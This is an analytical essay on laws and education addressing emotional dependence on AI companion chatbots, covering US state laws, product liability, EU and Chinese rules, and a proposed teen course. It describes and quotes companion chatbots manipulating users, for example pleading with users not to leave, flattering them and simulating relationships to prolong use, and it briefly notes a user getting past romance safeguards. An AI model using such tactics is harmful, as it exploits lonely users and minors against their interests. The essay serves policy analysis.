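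The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, mainly requires operators to inform users. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and its core requirements took effect on 1 January 2026.

Operators have to tell adults that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. An app that openly advertises an AI girlfriend may therefore not have to give adult users this notice. The rule addresses deception, but Manoli and colleagues' interviews showed that people can become deeply attached without being deceived. Operators must also tell all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and must publish details of their protocol for conversations about suicide.

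If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI. At least every three hours during continuing use, it must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions. A 14-year-old who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night could go a year without seeing a required break reminder. The law doesn't limit how warm or flattering the companion can be, or what it can do to keep her talking.

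Anyone injured by a violation of California's SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Complying with SB 243 doesn't relieve an operator of its duties under other laws, so a company that shows every required notice can still face a claim that its product was badly designed.

California has already decided to go further. SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", which the governor approved on 10 September 2026, imposes design duties on operators that allow children to use their companions. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from:

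- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- expressing romantic interest, or praising the child excessively.

The first item covers any emotional reliance, excessive or not, but it restricts only encouragement of that reliance. A companion could still comfort a child after a bad day, as long as it didn't tell her to come back whenever she felt sad.

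The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. They turn off push notifications and lasting memory of past conversations, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Education supports these design rules, because operators must promote the controls to parents through reminders and tutorials. From 2028 operators must also test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, but they don't have to test whether children become less dependent.

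These duties begin on 1 July 2027, but SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's requirements for minors, and that deletion has no start date of its own. GovBuddy notes that most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year. If the deletion does too, then for the first half of 2027 California will require neither the old break reminders for children nor the new limits, unless another law fills the gap.

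### New York's twelve banned features

New York's second law relies even less on informing users. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), usually written S9051B, bars operators from providing any of twelve "unsafe" features to minors from 1 January 2027. Several are forms of relationship-seeking behaviour, such as suggesting that the chatbot feels human emotions, implying a personal relationship with the user, or making emotional appeals. Others include flattery, unsolicited questions about the user's feelings, and encouragement to keep conversations secret or withdraw from other people.

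The law applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, including systems not sold as companions. It makes exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service, but would probably cover ChatGPT.

A warning doesn't make any of these features lawful for a child. The law also voids contract terms that shift liability for a violation to users in exchange for access to the service. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, repayment of profits, and destruction of unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms trained on it.

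Adults can still have all twelve features under this law once the operator has confirmed by an approved method that they are not minors. A user's statement that they are over 18 doesn't count. In practice, an operator must treat every user as a minor until it has checked their age.

### Warnings and safer designs in product liability

Product liability law allows people to sue over harm from a defective product. They can claim that the company should have told users about a risk (failure to warn), or that it should have built the product differently, whatever warnings it gave (defective design).

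The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published by the American Law Institute in 1998, summarises this area of law. It isn't a statute, but many US courts follow it. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

Under the *Restatement*, a company that can reasonably design a risk out of its product generally has to do so instead of issuing a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. Warnings may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow them. Trials have found some of the same weaknesses in user education.

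The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic was injured when he fitted a tyre to a wheel rim of the wrong size and it exploded. The tyre carried a prominent label warning against this, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. The court still upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because the jury had evidence that a safer tyre design was available.

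Not every court takes this view. Under the 1965 *Restatement (Second)*, a seller may assume people will read and heed a warning, and a product is not defective if it is safe when they do. A company that had warned users about dependence would much prefer a court that followed this older text.

Some invented figures show why a partial warning may not be enough. Suppose an AI companion has a million users, and its messages urging people to stay seriously harm 20 of them a year. At $500,000 per case, the harm totals $10 million. A warning that prevents a quarter of the cases leaves 15, or $7.5 million of harm. If deleting the messages would prevent all 20 cases and cost $300,000, the company could prevent that remaining $7.5 million of harm for $300,000. The company might count lost revenue from shorter sessions as an added cost, but it would then have to argue that keeping people talking against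 their wishes was a benefit worth protecting.

A user who brings a product liability claim must prove that the defect caused an injury, which is difficult when loneliness led them to the companion in the first place. US courts also restrict compensation for emotional harm without physical injury. Someone who has lost sleep and let friendships lapse may be overreliant and still have no viable claim. Product liability therefore suits rare disasters better than the more common harm of growing dependence.

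### What courts have said about chatbots

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son, a Character.AI user, died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including those for defective design and failure to warn. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. At that stage, she was not prepared to accept the company's argument that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

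That distinction is hard to apply to relationship-seeking behaviour. Missing age checks are clearly a feature of the app, but a message such as "please don't leave me" could be described as either expression or the predictable result of how a company trained its model. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports the second description, since they adjusted relationship-seeking with a single multiplier, much as an engineer would adjust any other part of a product.

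The Florida case never reached a jury. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over minors' use of chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Settlements compensate families but don't establish whether a warning would have been a defence. The ruling came before trial, when a judge assumes the facts alleged are true, so it shows only that such claims can proceed.

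Other plaintiffs are trying different arguments. Adam Raine's parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. In October 2026 eight states sued the company under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Such claims don't require a court to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

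### Disclosure, manipulation and liability in the EU

Besides its provision on AI literacy, the EU's AI Act has two parts that are especially relevant to AI companions. The first, Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Providers must tell users by the first interaction, but the article doesn't require regular reminders. They can easily comply with a single line of text, as they can with California's rule for adults.

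Article 5 is stricter. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. These bans protect adults as well as children, and a disclosure is not an automatic defence. But a companion that makes many people slightly more dependent could fall below the threshold of significant harm.

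The revised Product Liability Directive covers software explicitly. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and allows compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health. Its preamble states, much like the *Restatement*, that information supplied with a product can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

Hong Wu of the University of Oxford argues in a 2026 article that this framework still fits AI companions badly. The abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026), lists three mismatches.

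1. EU law reasons in terms of individual rights, but the harm arises within a relationship. A user may consent to every conversation and still end up isolated.

2. The law treats vulnerability as fixed, but it can emerge through use. A healthy adult with a good job might not belong to any group named in Article 5 on the first day, and might be unable to get through an evening without the companion a year later.

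3. Product rules assess an object for safety, but a companion provides something closer to continuing care. A model could pass every test before release and become harmful only after months with a particular person.

Wu proposes a relational duty of care, which would arise when a user is in serious need and fall mainly on the company operating the application. Courts and regulators would use it to interpret existing rights and safety standards. This would suit overreliance better than a one-off disclosure, since operators would have to respond to what was happening to the user. But to notice serious need, they would have to monitor some of the most private conversations people have. The new directive may already cover part of the problem, such as when dependence leads to diagnosed depression.

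### China's draft rules on dependence

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025 and opened them to comment until 25 January 2026. Under the draft, providers must not design these services to replace social interaction, control users psychologically or induce addiction. They must also assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene if they find extreme emotions or addiction.

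The draft also calls for notices, but some depend on how a person uses the service. Users would see a reminder that they are talking to an AI when the provider detects signs of excessive dependence, and a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Services that offer emotional companionship would have to provide an easy way to leave and stop promptly when a user asks.

Of the rules described here, these come closest to regulating overreliance itself rather than what the companion says. They would also give companies a legal reason to keep emotional records on their users. A provider could use a dependence score to intervene, or to identify the people least likely to cancel.

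### A companion that pleads with a user to stay

De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps often respond to farewells with manipulative messages. Suppose a user says good night and her companion replies, "Please don't go, I'll be so lonely without you," while a line at the bottom of the screen states that the companion is an AI and not human. The table shows whether that notice would make the message lawful.

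| Rule | If she is 15 | If she is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California (now) | Yes, with the other required notices | Yes |
| SB 1119, California (July 2027) | No | Yes, if the operator has established her age |
| S9051B, New York (January 2027) | No | Yes, if the operator has checked her age |
| Washington's law (January 2027) | No | Probably |
| US product liability | Probably not, if the message caused an injury | Probably not, if the message caused an injury |
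| EU disclosure rule | Yes | Yes |
| EU ban on manipulation | No, if significant harm is likely | No, if significant harm is likely |
| China's draft rules | No, if the message obstructs her exit | No, if the message obstructs her exit |

In New York, the message would probably fall under three banned features, since it makes an emotional appeal, suggests human feelings and implies a relationship. Washington's law, the most specific, bars chatbots from guilting or pressuring minors into staying in a conversation, according to OPB's *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (2026). Oregon's law, which also takes effect in January 2027, prohibits messages that simulate distress when a user wants to disengage (BillTrack50, 2026).

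Under product liability law, the notice is weak because it states what the companion is, which the user probably knew, and doesn't mention any risk of dependence. A better warning might be, "This companion may try to keep you talking, and some users find it hard to stop." That would help the company defend against a failure-to-warn claim, but it would also show that the company knew about the problem. The alternative design, a companion that replies "Good night", would cost little and take nothing useful away from the user.

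She would still need an injury that a court recognises. If she stays for twenty more minutes and goes to bed annoyed, she has no realistic claim. At 30, she would then depend mostly on regulators or on the company choosing to remove the message.

### Objections to design duties

A notice is easier to define than several of the features New York bans. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, told the Associated Press, in a story republished by ABC News, that some categories are broadly worded or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays the organisation's example of a chatbot that praises a child for confiding in it. Such praise might count as ordinary kindness or as unlawful flattery. The law also applies to outputs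 "at any point" in an interaction, so a single unexpected sentence might be a violation.

These are good reasons to draft more precisely, but they don't apply equally to every design duty. A company can test fairly easily whether its companion pleads with people who say goodbye, but deciding whether praise is excessive takes much more judgement.

A law that protects only children makes age checks harder to avoid, because companies must find out which users are children. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft of New York's law would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, and that its age-verification mandate conflicted with its focus on users the operator knows to be minors. The final version defines a protected minor by the operator's actual knowledge, but still requires age checks before anyone can use the restricted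 features.

New York tries to limit how much privacy people lose to age checks. Operators must delete age information immediately after use, with narrow exceptions, and offer at least one method that either avoids government identification or preserves anonymity. California allows operators to skip age checks if they give everyone most of the protections meant for children. This avoids collecting age data, but it also restricts what kind of companion adults may have.

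The First Amendment is a further obstacle to design rules in the US. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says New York's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns. Courts have generally been more willing to let governments require a plain factual disclosure than to let them restrict speech because of its content. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because minors have free speech rights too. Legislators may therefore prefer notices, which are easier to defend in court, even if a design change would do more for users. Limits on session length or push notifications may be easier to defend than bans on flattery, since they don't depend on what the chatbot says.

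The most important objection for users is that design duties could remove support they value. New York restricts the use of personal information that a user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Brinsa repeats another example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The rule may bar the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. It could also stop the chatbot from asking a bullied pupil how school went after a frightening day.

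California's time limits could also be hardest on children with the least help at home. If no parent's account is linked to the child's, the one-hour limit can't be changed, and the text makes no general exception for a child in the middle of a distressing conversation. The crisis protocol would still apply if the child mentioned suicide, but many distressing conversations don't involve suicide.

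## Does promoting user education displace developers' obligations?

Promoting user education could weaken AI developers' obligations, though nobody has shown that it does. In several experiments, offering people a mild remedy aimed at individuals made them less willing to support a stronger law, and tobacco companies ran youth programmes partly to avoid regulation. But other experiments found no such effect, and US states have imposed design requirements on companion chatbots while AI education was growing.

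### What the displacement claim says

The displacement claim is that promoting user education makes design duties weaker or less likely than they would otherwise be. A more modest claim, easily confused with it, is that education is insufficient because it leaves much overreliance in place. Education can be insufficient without displacing anything, as when a school teaches a nearly useless course in the same year that its state passes a strict law. The disappointing trials of phishing training and gambling lessons are evidence only for the more modest claim.

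A company's motives for promoting user education don't determine whether that education displaces developers' obligations. A company could fund lessons to keep regulators away and be regulated anyway. A sincere teacher could promote the same lessons and unintentionally persuade parents that no law is needed.

How much displacement matters depends on how well the education works. Suppose a design duty would cut overreliance by 10% and has a 50% chance of becoming law, so its expected benefit is 5%. An education programme that cuts overreliance by 4% would do net harm only if promoting it reduced that chance to about 10% or less:

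4% + (0.10 × 9.6%) ≈ 5%

The duty now removes 9.6% instead of 10%, because it acts on the 96% of overreliance that education leaves. If the programme cut overreliance by only 1%, reducing the chance of a law from 50% to 40% would cancel its benefit. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the two claims are connected, because the less a programme reduces overreliance, the less displacement it takes to make promoting it a mistake.

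### Changing the players or changing the rules

The best-known argument for displacement comes from Chater and Loewenstein (2023), two behavioural scientists who had spent about twenty years designing the kind of remedy they now criticise. *The i-frame and the s-frame* distinguishes policies that help individuals choose better under existing rules (the i-frame) from policies that change the rules (the s-frame). Teaching users to resist a chatbot's emotional appeals belongs to the i-frame, while banning those appeals belongs to the s-frame.

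They first argue that individual remedies have small effects. In 126 trials by two American "nudge units", the average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in studies published in academic journals. They are more concerned that these remedies draw attention away from stronger ones. People who have started to see a problem one way find it hard to see it another way. People also tend to treat blame as a fixed quantity, so the more they assign to users, the less they assign to producers. And someone who has taken one step against a problem may worry about it less.

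Companies that oppose regulation benefit when people treat social problems as individual responsibilities, and Chater and Loewenstein describe how such companies have promoted this view of climate change, obesity, retirement savings and plastic waste. Research methods can add to the bias toward individual solutions, because randomly assigning a lesson is much easier than randomly assigning a law. This is less of a problem for chatbots, since Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of one.

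One of many replies published with the article, Sunstein's *The real world of policymaking* (2023), denies that the effect exists outside surveys. Sunstein worked on more than 2,000 regulations in the US government and knows of no case in which an individual remedy stopped a systemic one. He thinks it more plausible that individual remedies alert officials to a problem. In their response, *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023), Chater and Loewenstein say other senior policymakers have told them of cases in which individual remedies did stop systemic ones. These recollections don't settle much, since officials are unlikely to notice when a bill is never drafted because an awareness campaign seemed to be enough.

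Zhao and Chen argue that individual remedies can increase support for systemic reform. Chater and Loewenstein accept that this sometimes happens and that both are usually needed. But they fear that policymakers will adopt individual remedies, which are easier, in the hope of avoiding systemic reform.

*The "hearts-and-minds frame"* (Kristal and Davidai, 2023) is the reply to Chater and Loewenstein that is hardest on education. Kristal and Davidai think the criticism of individual remedies is too harsh in general but justified for education. In one trial they cite, teaching patients not to take antibiotics needlessly had no effect, while showing doctors how their prescribing compared with their colleagues' prevented more than 76,000 prescriptions in six months. Their own preliminary research suggests that people prefer remedies that change beliefs to remedies that change behaviour directly.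 If so, enthusiasm for lessons on AI companions might displace laws as well as better tools for individuals, such as the voluntary time limits that reduced social media use.

Chater and Loewenstein also doubt that targeted lessons change behaviour, but they value general education because informed citizens are more likely to vote for wise policies. A course explaining how companies profit from users' attachment might therefore build support for imposing design duties on developers.

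### Experiments on a carbon tax

Chater and Loewenstein's most direct evidence for displacement is six experiments that Loewenstein published with David Hagmann and Emily Ho in 2019. The researchers asked Americans whether they would introduce a $40-a-ton carbon tax. Some people could also choose a nudge that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Later experiments varied which policy people considered first, and some replaced the carbon tax with a higher social security tax and the energy nudge with automatic enrolment in a retirement plan.

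| Experiment | Support for the tax alone, or considered first | Support with a nudge available, or considered first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 2. Carbon tax, standard description | 72% | 63%* |
| 2. Carbon tax, costs emphasised | 46% | 38%* |
| 3. Carbon tax and green nudge | 45% | 26% |
| 3. Carbon tax and retirement nudge | 44% | 44% |
| 4. Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| 4. Social security tax | 59% | 41% |
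| 5. Carbon tax, policy school alumni | 76% | 59% |
| 5. Social security tax, policy school alumni | 64% | 54%* |
| 6. Carbon tax | 70% | 60%* |

*Chance could explain the difference.

Support fell in every comparison except the one with an unrelated nudge, which suggests that people weren't just reluctant to choose two policies at once. The alumni were no less affected than anyone else, although more than half had held a job in which they influenced policy.

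In the sixth experiment, the researchers told some participants that the nudge would do little to reduce emissions. Among those participants, 72% supported the tax, and support for the nudge stayed about the same. So people may give up on a stronger policy only when they overestimate the mild one. A school is less likely to weaken support for a law if it tells parents its course will help some pupils a little than if it promises to keep children safe.

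These were hypothetical choices made in one sitting, and a carbon tax differs importantly from a design duty. The researchers think the nudge appealed to people because it offered false hope of solving the problem without the cost. A carbon tax raises respondents' own bills, but a ban on manipulative farewells has no obvious cost for parents, so they have less reason to look for an alternative than a legislator under pressure from the industry may have.

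*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing education. In two experiments with 1,800 people, some read about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others read about taxes and mandates. Those who read about individual policies were more likely to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem, and to donate to a group that educates people rather than one that seeks systemic reform. But this comparison can't show whether reading about campaigns reduced support for reform or reading about mandates increased it.

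*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports no displacement in two experiments with about 1,200 people in Iran and Australia. In the second experiment, one group rated eight individual policies, a second rated eight systemic policies, and a third took a science quiz. The three groups supported systemic climate policies about equally. Each group had around 200 people, usually enough to detect an effect as large as the average in the 2019 experiments.

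This study differed from the earlier work in that participants rated a list of policies instead of deciding whether to introduce a tax, a nudge or both. Ghasemi and colleagues also point out that participants in *Costly Distractions* had to propose their own policies, which may have kept the examples they had just read in their minds. In Ghasemi and colleagues' own results, Australians who said they saw more individual advice in daily life supported climate policies slightly less. This fits the displacement claim, although other differences between people could explain it.

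Across both sets of experiments, displacement seems most likely when people see the mild policy as a replacement for the strong one. None of the experiments dealt with chatbots.

### When the fun stops

British bookmakers are a well-documented case of an industry educating its own customers. In 2014 four of the largest, William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power, set up the Senet Group in response to public concern about gambling and its advertising. From 2015 the group ran a campaign that offered tips for staying in control and used the slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop". The group said that about 40% of UK gambling companies were displaying the message in 2018. The original artwork showed the word "fun" larger than the final "stop", but the group later adjusted the sizes.

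*When the Fun Stops, Stop* (van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues, 2021) analysed the group's interviews, adverts and submissions to government, and found that the group consistently described harm as the problem of a small, vulnerable minority. Its chair told a BBC radio station about meeting people who had lost their homes and concluding that the industry had done nothing to cause it, which would mean the industry had nothing to redesign.

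The group also said that the campaign worked, based on surveys of about 2,000 adults each that measured whether people recognised the slogan and said it had prompted them to gamble more responsibly. In 2018 the Advertising Standards Authority rejected the group's claim that the campaign reduced harm. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues describe two later experiments on betting. One found that the slogan had little or no effect, and the other found either no benefit or an increase in the share of their money that people bet.

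This is good evidence of responsibility shifting, but it doesn't show what Parliament would have done without the campaign. In April 2019, while the campaign was running, the British government cut the maximum stake on betting-shop machines from £100 to £2. The campaign may have delayed stricter rules or softened others, but it didn't prevent a major change to the product.

The gambling industry in Britain also funds education in schools. *Agnogenic practices* (van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) examines three industry-funded youth programmes, which it describes as key policy responses to gambling harm. The earlier paper recommends that people independent of the industry develop, run and evaluate such education.

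The tobacco industry provides better evidence of motive because its internal documents became public. Youth Today's *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs* (2002) summarises Anne Landman and Stanton Glantz's study of Philip Morris documents. The company judged the success of its youth programmes partly by whether there were fewer laws restricting its sales and whether laws favourable to the industry were passed. *Harmful Marketing* describes a campaign that supposedly helped parents keep their children from smoking. The industry introduced it in states considering restrictions on marketing to young people, and used it to reassure politicians that they didn't need to regulate.

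According to *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, earlier research found that such programmes forestalled effective laws, gave companies a defence in court and drew money away from programmes that worked. This is the closest to a demonstrated case of displacement. However, much of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, in which staff may have exaggerated the success of lobbying projects to their managers.

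Education from other sources had better results. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) followed young Americans who had seen two national campaigns. Those who remembered the independent "truth" campaign were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered the industry-sponsored "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign were more likely to say they intended to smoke soon, though not significantly more likely to start. The comparison suggests that it matters who designs the education, but it doesn't prove that the industry's adverts backfired, because young people who were already curious about cigarettes may have paid more attention to them.

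### What AI companies teach and fund

AI companies now pay for user education too. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, announced a training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. That is about $58 for each of the 400,000 teachers the academy aims to reach over five years. The academy mainly trains teachers to use AI in their work, which may well bring the companies customers but is a poor substitute for making AI companions safer.

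OpenAI provides a more relevant example. In December 2025 it published advice for teenagers on using AI responsibly and for parents on how to talk about it. That month it also added rules for conversations with under-18s to the document that sets out how its models should behave. If OpenAI were using education purely as a substitute for design rules, it would have had no reason to add them, although the rules were voluntary and OpenAI can change them.

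The questions AI companies ask also suggest that they haven't left everything to users. For *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), researchers consulted AI companies about young users. The companies' most common questions were about design, such as how human a chatbot should seem and whether to limit the length of conversations. But companies that agree to such consultations may be more conscientious than the rest, and even they may not act on the answers.

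Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, requires providers and deployers of AI systems to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff and others operating the systems for them have sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy.

Neither version requires companies to educate lonely customers. The Commission's proposal also isn't a good example of displacement, because it would have relaxed companies' duty to educate and, in the same package, delayed the Act's rules on building high-risk systems safely.

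### Blaming misuse in court

In the Raine case, OpenAI placed responsibility on the user more directly than in any of its guides. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents argue that ChatGPT was unsafe by design. In its November 2025 answer to their lawsuit, OpenAI said that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It cited its terms of use, which barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

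In California, where the family sued, misuse generally defeats a product liability claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, though a user's own fault can reduce the compensation. A company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot. That argument will be even harder to make in future cases because OpenAI now publishes estimates of how many of its users show signs of emotional attachment.

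This defence shifts responsibility onto users, but it doesn't depend on education. OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which few people read, and on the chatbot's own replies. Education would help displace developers' obligations if courts began to treat a family guide or a school course as proof that a user knew and accepted the risks. The lawsuit may also have led OpenAI to take on more responsibility, since it introduced parental controls about a month after the family sued.

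### Parental controls or a duty of care

Two policy groups in Washington disagree about how much the law should demand of developers. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) sets out the position of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose argues that parents can adapt controls to their own children, whereas bans and age checks cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults. Nearly 100 state bills could also leave companies with conflicting rules.

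ITIF supports digital literacy, but not simply as a substitute for regulation. It advises against relying on warning labels to educate users. It wants Congress to require device makers to let parents mark an account as a child's, and to require apps to block age-restricted content on those accounts. It also wants rules for conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

However, it opposes several of the duties most relevant to overreliance. Ambrose warns against legal time limits, "scapegoating" sycophancy and describing heavy use as addiction. Under ITIF's proposals, parents could still set time limits themselves, but this would work only if they knew about their children's conversations.

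Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a duty of care, which would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their products and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary safety features that hinder growth. It notes that large AI companies have kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Promises by large companies also won't stop teenagers from moving to apps with fewer safeguards.

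These are strong reasons not to rely on companies' promises, but they aren't evidence against teaching users. A duty of care would also leave a lot for courts to decide. Suicide is clearly a foreseeable harm, but a judge might struggle to say when a 15-year-old's nightly conversations became a foreseeable harm too. A duty limited to minors also wouldn't protect adults who overrely on AI assistants.

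The two groups' proposals overlap more than their rhetoric suggests, since both would impose some legal requirements for children in crisis. They differ most over a child whose parents never open the settings. Under a duty of care, the developer would still have to make the chatbot reasonably safe for that child.

### What would show displacement for AI

The best evidence against displacement is that AI companion laws and AI education spread at the same time. Most of the twelve state companion laws require more than notices to protect minors. California added design duties within a year of passing its first companion law, which relied mostly on notices. This suggests that informing users was not enough to satisfy legislators.

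Still, even though education and regulation grew together, the laws might have come earlier or covered adults without the academies and family guides. Federal policy fits displacement better. President Trump signed an order promoting AI education in schools in April 2025, and as of November 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, no federal law specifically required companies to test chatbots for harm to children. But Congress has been slow to regulate technology companies for decades, so displacement isn't needed to explain the lack of such a law.

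A survey experiment would be the easiest way to test the claim. Researchers could randomly assign parents to three groups. The first would hear about a new school course on AI companions, the second would hear about the course and its modest effects, and the third would hear about something unrelated. All three would then be asked whether they support a ban on AI companions manipulating users who try to say goodbye. If support fell only in the first group, the problem would be exaggerated claims about education rather than education itself, and such claims are much easier to correct.

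Public opinion is only part of the process, so researchers would also need to examine how bills change. If legislators repeatedly removed a design duty after companies offered to fund lessons, that would suggest displacement, especially if their statements linked the two. California's SB 1119 instead combined design duties with tutorials for parents. Comparing states that adopted AI literacy requirements early with those that didn't might help too, but twelve laws are too few to separate the effect of education from that of local politics.

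Company records could show why companies promote user education. Lawsuits made the tobacco industry's documents public, and lawsuits against AI companies might reveal whether anyone there judged a family guide by how many bills it helped to block. No study of any of these kinds seems to exist for AI. Most of the education programmes and all of the companion laws date from 2025 or later, so displacement could be happening before anyone has had time to measure it.

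## What could a better education programme do, and how should it be tested?

A better programme would spend less time on how chatbots work and more on ending conversations, finding human company and helping people who already show signs of dependence. Researchers have tested some of these parts against other problems, but no published trial seems to have measured an education programme's effect on emotional dependence on AI. Researchers in Hong Kong and California registered the closest thing to such a trial in April 2026, but it probably won't settle whether education reduces this dependence.

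### What education can do that product rules can't

Design duties protect people only on products that a regulator can reach. A teenager can also talk to a companion from a small foreign company, or run one on a home computer using a publicly available model, and what she learned in a lesson still applies there. Some users also get around restrictions. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a paper on young adults in romantic relationships with AI, one woman said she could eventually bypass safeguards against such relationships, and that the companion's gentle refusals hurt.

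Other gaps are easier to close by changing the law. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that rules limited to companion apps miss most emotional support from AI, because people get it from general assistants. New York's second law already covers minors' use of those assistants.

Education can also help parents notice trouble. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops et al., 2026) compared 1,489 Reddit posts about young people's AI companions from teenagers' forums with 139 from parents' forums. Emotional support came up as a benefit in 27% of the teenagers' posts and 5% of the parents'. Parents more often raised sexual content as a risk (47% compared with 6%).

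Berkane and colleagues think parents notice problems that have visible signs. Parents can see hours of late-night use, and a sexual message stands out when they read the chat, but a chat in which a child vents about a quarrel looks like any other. Parents who post on Reddit may have just discovered something alarming, so the percentages don't describe parents in general. Still, they suggest what a guide for parents should cover. Most of the strategies parents described involved restricting or supervising use, but parents would have to ask their child to learn what the child gets from the chatbot.

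A guide could also teach parents to look for patterns. Berkane and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which parents treated single events, such as a flirtatious message, as high risk, while child development experts looked at what happened over time. A parent who reacts only to shocking messages might not notice that their child has slowly stopped seeing friends.

Finally, a school can introduce a lonely pupil to a counsellor or to other pupils, which is more direct than having a chatbot display a helpline number, as a law can require.

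### A possible course

The table sets out a short course for teenagers. None of it has been tested against attachment to AI.

| When | What pupils do | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | Learn why a company might want long conversations | Warnings about motives made people harder for AI to persuade |
| Session 2 | Practise ending a conversation | Practice helped pupils question a chatbot's answers |
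| Session 3 | Plan whom to contact when lonely | Contact with a person reduced loneliness, but the planning is untested |
| Months 2 and 6 | Review and practise the same skills | Boosters prolonged some lessons on misinformation |

Users often separate the companion from the company, which is a problem for the first session. Most participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* did so, blaming bad experiences on the company or on regulators. A pupil could therefore leave the lesson angry with the company but just as attached to the companion.

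Lessons may work better if they start from particular messages. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a woman whose AI companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Another user complained of being tired of studying, and his companion turned the conversation to its own needs. Pupils could read such messages and discuss who benefits if the user stays. The teacher shouldn't claim that someone at the company planned each message, since a model can pick up this behaviour from training on users' ratings.

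In the second session, pupils would work in pairs. One would read out an AI companion's reply to "good night", and the other would leave without apologising or explaining. The manipulative replies that De Freitas and colleagues collected would make good scripts. Some described physically holding the user back, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

Rehearsal is worth trying because facts don't seem to remove the guilt. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), an analysis of 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companions, found that knowing a companion was artificial did not stop users feeling guilt, obligation or grief. But pupils are unlikely to feel guilty about leaving a classmate who is reading from a card, so the skill may not transfer. For homework, pupils who use companions could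 end a real conversation with their companion at a time they had chosen, then note what it said and how they felt.

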